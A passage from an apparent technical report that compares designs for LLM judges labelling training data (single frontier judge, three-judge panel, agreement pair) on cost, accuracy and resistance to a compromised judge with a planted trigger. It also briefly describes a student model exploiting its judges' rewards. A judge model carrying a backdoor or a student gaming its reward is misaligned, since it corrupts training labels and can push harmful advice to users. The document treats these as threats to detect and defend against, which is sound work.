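Prices for open-weight models vary much more. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10 (Blanco, *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026*, 2026). Doubleword hosts an August release of DeepSeek V4 Pro for $1.32 and $3.96, and halves both prices for jobs that can wait 24 hours (Doubleword, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*). DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak (LLM Reference, *DeepSeek V4.1 Models by DeepSeek*, 2026). TechNode (2026) reported at the launch that peak rates are double.

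| Model | Input | Output | One million pairs, both orders | With batch or off-peak discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $64,000 | $32,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $64,000 | $32,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 | $16,000 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.32 | $3.96 | $7,920 | $3,960 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 | $1.20 | $2,100 | $1,050 |

The three open-weight models in the table would make a poor panel because DeepSeek built two of them, and those two could decide every vote. Other developers sell models at about V4.1 Flash's price. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* lists input prices of $0.14 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and $0.10 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. If their output prices are similar too, a panel of three such judges would cost about $3,150 with discounts, a tenth of the frontier judge's bill. Replacing one of the three with Kimi K3.1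 Pro would raise the bill to about $18,100.

These figures go out of date quickly, especially for open-weight models. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked 421 models on one marketplace daily for 90 days and counted 732 price changes, 97% of them on open-weight models. The median change was 21%. Hosts also charge different prices for the same weights. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists prices for V4.1 Flash from $0.105/$0.42 to $0.30/$1.20. Choosing the cheapest host could save a few hundred dollars on this job, but it may mean trusting a company the developer knows nothing about.

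### Reasoning tokens and answer order

The number of output tokens is the least certain part of the estimate. Willison had GPT-6.2 Astra draw a pelican on a bicycle at several reasoning settings. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at "high" and 88.71 cents at "max". Judging two short answers should take less thought, but the setting will still matter. If the frontier judge wrote 3,000 tokens per verdict instead of 500, its discounted bill would rise from $32,000 to $132,000.

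Some models don't allow reasoning to be turned off. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's service rejects requests to that model with reasoning set to "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the same restriction for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and says to remove the option that returns token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. So a developer can't use GPT-6 Astra to produce labels the way *Constitutional AI* did, by reading the probabilities of (A) and (B).

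A judge that only gives a verdict is much cheaper. With 10 output tokens, V4.1 Flash would label the million pairs in both orders for about $460. Raychev and colleagues found that verdict-only judges usually produced better students, so this option is worth testing before the developer pays for reasoning.

Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $830 per million verdicts for V4.1 Flash, which is within the $525 to $1,050 estimated above. Its 5,003 verdicts cost 66 times as much as Jev's, which cost $0.063 in total. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about five times as much as DeepSeek's model for the same set of judgments, although both are in their makers' cheaper tiers. Measuring the bill on a few hundred real items is therefore safer than comparing price lists.

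Judging each pair in both answer orders doubles every total. The developer could instead show each pair once, in a random order. A judge's bias toward the first answer would then cause scattered errors instead of consistently skewing the results, but the developer would not learn which verdicts depend on the order. In the example, this saves $16,000 with a frontier judge but only about $500 with V4.1 Flash, so the second order is probably worth keeping for a judge that cheap.

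During reinforcement learning, the discounts mostly disappear because training can't pause for hours until the rewards arrive. If the pipeline compares every pair among sixteen answers to each prompt, a million comparisons also cover only about 8,300 prompts.

### Running a judge on one's own machines

V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters and an MIT license, which permits commercial use. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 276 gigabytes. Suppose a machine large enough to run the model rents for $20 an hour, an invented figure. The $1,050 that DeepSeek charges for the job would pay for 52 hours of rental. Renting would break even only if the machine produced more than ten verdicts a second, or about 5,300 output tokens a second, for all 52 hours.

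A developer who can't keep the machine that busy will pay more than DeepSeek charges. The better reason to host a judge is to control when the model changes. TechNode reported that on September 10, 2026, DeepSeek told customers it would start routing V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash four days later. Anyone who had tested V4 Pro as a judge and used DeepSeek's own service would then have received verdicts from a different model, while a downloaded copy would have stayed the same.

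### Human labels can cost more than all the verdicts

Testing the judges with a 2-point margin of error takes about 1,540 trusted labels. At Lambert's price of one to ten dollars per human comparison, these labels cost $1,540 to $15,400. That is much less than a frontier judge costs, but it can be several times the cost of a cheap panel. The same labels can test every candidate, so comparing ten judges takes no more human work than testing one.

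Escalation is far more expensive. A frontier judge and a weaker one with an error correlation of 0.4 disagree on 16.4% of items, or 164,000 in this job. Sending these items to people would cost $164,000 at $1 per item and $1.64 million at $10. Sending them to the other frontier model would cost about $5,200 at batch prices, though that model is likely to repeat some of the first one's mistakes.

### What became of the sevenfold saving

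Verga and colleagues estimated that their panel of three small models was seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo. In 2024 the whole panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. At those prices and with the token counts used here, judging a million pairs, each shown in one order, would cost $4,000 with the panel and $30,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, which is 7.5 times as much.

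A frontier judge costs about the same today, at $32,000, but small models have become much cheaper. OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Haiku 5.5. A modern version of the 2024 panel, with these two models and V4.1 Flash at its peak price, would cost $1,850, increasing the saving over a frontier judge from 7.5-fold to about 17-fold. However, two of the three judges would be subject to OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on training other models.

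Most of the saving comes from using small models, so a panel of strong open-weight models saves much less. Three judges at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price would cost $24,000, only a quarter less than the frontier judge. If the frontier judge ran in batch and the panel didn't, the panel would cost more. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026) compared 358 models and found that closed ones cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones. At that ratio, three open-weight judges cost a little over half as much as one closed judge.

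### The three designs side by side

The table below uses the discounted prices and both answer orders. As before, the frontier judge is right on 90% of items, each weaker judge is right on 80%, and any two judges have an error correlation of 0.4. Every judge has an illustrative 5% risk of being compromised.

| | One frontier judge | Three weaker judges | Agreement pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 82.5% | 91.9% of kept labels |
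| Chance that an attacker decides the label | 5% | 0.73% | 0.25% |
| Cost of verdicts | $32,000 | $3,150 | $33,050 |
| Items escalated | 0 | 0 | 164,000 |

The agreement pair is harder to control than the panel because an attacker must compromise both of its judges, rather than any two of three. But there is a 9.75% chance that at least one judge in the pair is compromised, and that judge could suppress a subject by veto unless people settle the disputes. Having people settle them also raises clean accuracy to 93.2%.

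A developer who already pays for a frontier judge can add a weaker one for about 3% more and use it only to flag items where the two disagree, keeping the frontier judge's label on those items.

A random sample of the disputes would probably miss an attack on the frontier judge. If one item in a thousand contains the trigger, the weaker judge would dispute about 800 of the 1,000 affected labels. These would be mixed with about 164,000 ordinary disputes, so a sample of 1,000 disputes would contain about five caused by the attack. A program that counts disputes by word or subject would be more likely to find it. If the trigger is a brand name, the judges would disagree on about 80% of the items that contain it, compared with 16% of the rest.

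### Where the two sides part

The panel greatly reduces the chance that an attacker controls the labels. Yet on the triggered items themselves, the single frontier judge is right more often on average. If $p$ is each judge's risk, the expected accuracies are

$$A_1=0.9\,(1-p)$$

$$A_3=0.825\,(1-p)^3+0.704\times 3p\,(1-p)^2$$

The first term of $A_3$ covers a panel with no compromised judge. The second covers a panel with one compromised judge, which gives the right label only if both honest judges are right. A panel with two or more compromised judges is always wrong.

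At a risk of 5%, the frontier judge's expected accuracy is 85.5% and the panel's is 80.2%. Dividing both formulas by $1-p$ leaves the frontier judge at 90%, while the panel's figure peaks at 86.6% when the risk is about 18%, so with these accuracies the panel is never ahead at equal risk.

The result changes if the weaker judges are slightly better, each right on 85% of items. The panel's clean accuracy is then 87.3%, and two honest judges are both right on 77.4% of items. At a 5% risk, the panel's expected accuracy is 85.3%, just below the frontier judge's. The panel is ahead when the risk is between about 5.5% and about 34%. Above that, an attacker is too likely to control two judges.

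The frontier judge is therefore the better choice in the main example for anyone who cares about the average label. Someone who fears a planted behavior may accept all the numbers above and still prefer the panel, because they don't think the average is the right thing to measure.

Expected accuracy is often the wrong measure for labels that will train a student model, because it counts ten wrong labels as equally bad whether they are scattered over ten subjects or all favor one brand of ibuprofen. Scattered errors weaken the training signal a little, but errors that all favor one brand may teach the student to recommend it to people who shouldn't take it. On triggered items, a compromised frontier judge's labels train the student toward the attacker's answer, while labels from a panel with one compromised judge usually still favor the right one.

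### Putting a price on a planted behavior

Let $H$ be the harm from a planted behavior, in dollars, and $v$ the value of one percentage point of clean accuracy. If $P$ is the chance of full control, $C$ the cost of verdicts and $a$ the clean accuracy in percent, the panel is the better choice when

$$(P_1-P_3)\,H+(C_1-C_3)>(a_1-a_3)\,v$$

In the example the panel saves $28,850 and gives up 7.5 points. If a point is worth less than about $3,800, the panel is better even without an attacker. If a point is worth $20,000, the answer depends on the harm:

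| Risks | Weaker judges at 80% | Weaker judges at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every judge | harm above $2.8 million | harm above $0.6 million |
| 1% for the frontier judge, 5% for each weaker one | harm above $44 million | harm above $9 million |

The frontier judge's own risk matters most here, and it is the number developers know least about. If it is 1%, the panel is worthwhile only for a very harmful behavior, such as dangerous medical advice to millions of people. A 1% common cause that affects only the weaker judges would raise the panel's risk to 1.7%, above the frontier judge's. The panel would then be less accurate and less secure than the frontier judge, so at these values it would not be worthwhile however harmful the behavior.

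The value of a point is also hard to estimate, because it depends on whether the panel's errors are random or follow a pattern. If they were random, the developer could make up for them by labeling about 50% more items, which would cost only $1,600 in verdicts plus the cost of producing the extra answers, and a single cheap judge would be better still. Extra labels don't remove errors that follow a pattern, so the developer has to examine the panel's mistakes as well as count them.

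To apply the same method to the agreement pair, suppose people settle every dispute for a dollar each and a point of accuracy is still worth $20,000. With a 5% risk for each judge, the pair is better than the frontier judge alone if the harm exceeds about $2.1 million. At ten dollars per dispute, the harm must exceed about $33 million. For most developers, whether full escalation is possible will depend on the price of human labor.

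This comparison leaves out the 13.5% chance that exactly one of the panel's judges is compromised. On a subject where the honest judges are weak, one compromised judge may be enough to mistrain the student. If the attacker is likely to choose such a subject, the developer should add some of that 13.5% to the panel's risk, which makes the panel less attractive.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Have trusted people label about 1,540 pairs from the actual task, with extra pairs for the few subjects where a planted behavior would do the most harm.
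2. Run every candidate judge on all of them with the prompt and reasoning setting planned for the real job. Store each verdict, the tokens used and the name of the model that answered. The last item matters because Fable 5.2 comes with safeguards that, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, send many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable Opus models.
3. On half of the pairs, find the trio whose majority is right most often. On the other half, compare that trio with the best single judge and count how often a strong and a weaker judge disagree.
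4. List what an attacker could control and which judges each entry reaches. Drop any trio in which one developer or host reaches two judges.
5. Work out the cost from the measured tokens and current prices, including human labels for escalated items.
6. Write down a low and a high guess for each judge's risk, for the harm and for the value of a point, and see whether the choice changes between them.
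7. Train a small student under each of the two best designs and have people grade the results.

If the panel's majority vote is within a point or two of the frontier judge's accuracy and no single company can decide the vote, the panel is a good choice because it is cheaper and harder to control. It may also be the only choice if suppliers' terms rule out every frontier judge.

A single frontier judge is the better choice if the gap is as wide as it was on LLMBar. It also makes sense if planted behavior could do little harm, as in a tool that suggests titles for short stories. Adding a weaker judge as an alarm is cheap enough to do in either case.

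The agreement pair suits a job with a wide accuracy gap and high potential harm, provided that people can check the disputes. If the budget covers only some disputes, they should start with those on sensitive subjects. Someone labeling medical answers might have pharmacists settle every dispute about drugs and keep the frontier judge's label on everything else.

If the guesses in step 6 lead to different designs, step 7 is the most useful tie-breaker. It also matters which mistake would be easier to undo. A developer who starts with a frontier judge and stores the pairs can relabel them with a panel later for a few thousand dollars.

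### Signs that the choice was wrong

With a single judge, the first sign of a problem may be a change in the bill. If the average number of tokens per verdict jumps while the items stay similar, the supplier has probably changed the model or its settings. A rise in reversals on the weekly set of 500 repeated items points to the same cause. Disagreements with the weaker judge that cluster on one brand or subject are more serious, and a person should read those items before training continues.

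A panel's judges should disagree with each other at a steady rate. In the example, all three agree on about 71% of items. If that rises to 85%, two of them may now be the same model, perhaps because a host replaced one. The developer can also have people check 200 unanimous labels, of which about 19 should be wrong. If 40 are wrong, the judges share more errors than the test set showed, and the panel is less accurate than planned.

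The best evidence about the agreement pair is how people settle its disputes. People should side with the frontier judge in about four out of five. If that share falls toward half, the frontier judge isn't worth its price on these items. If people almost always side with the frontier judge, settling the disputes costs more than it is worth as a quality check, though the weaker judge may still be useful as an alarm. If people side with the weaker judge on nearly every dispute about one subject, the frontier judge has either a strong bias or a trigger.

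If the student's reward keeps rising while people's grades for its answers stall or fall, the student has learned to exploit the judges. This can happen under any design, and adding another judge of the same kind is unlikely to help for long.

Once the developer finds a subject with bad labels, relabeling 1,000 pairs with a different frontier judge costs only about $32 at batch prices. Repairing the student takes more work because it has already learned from the old labels. The developer would have to go back to a copy saved before that training and train again from there, so such copies are worth keeping while the labels are in doubt.
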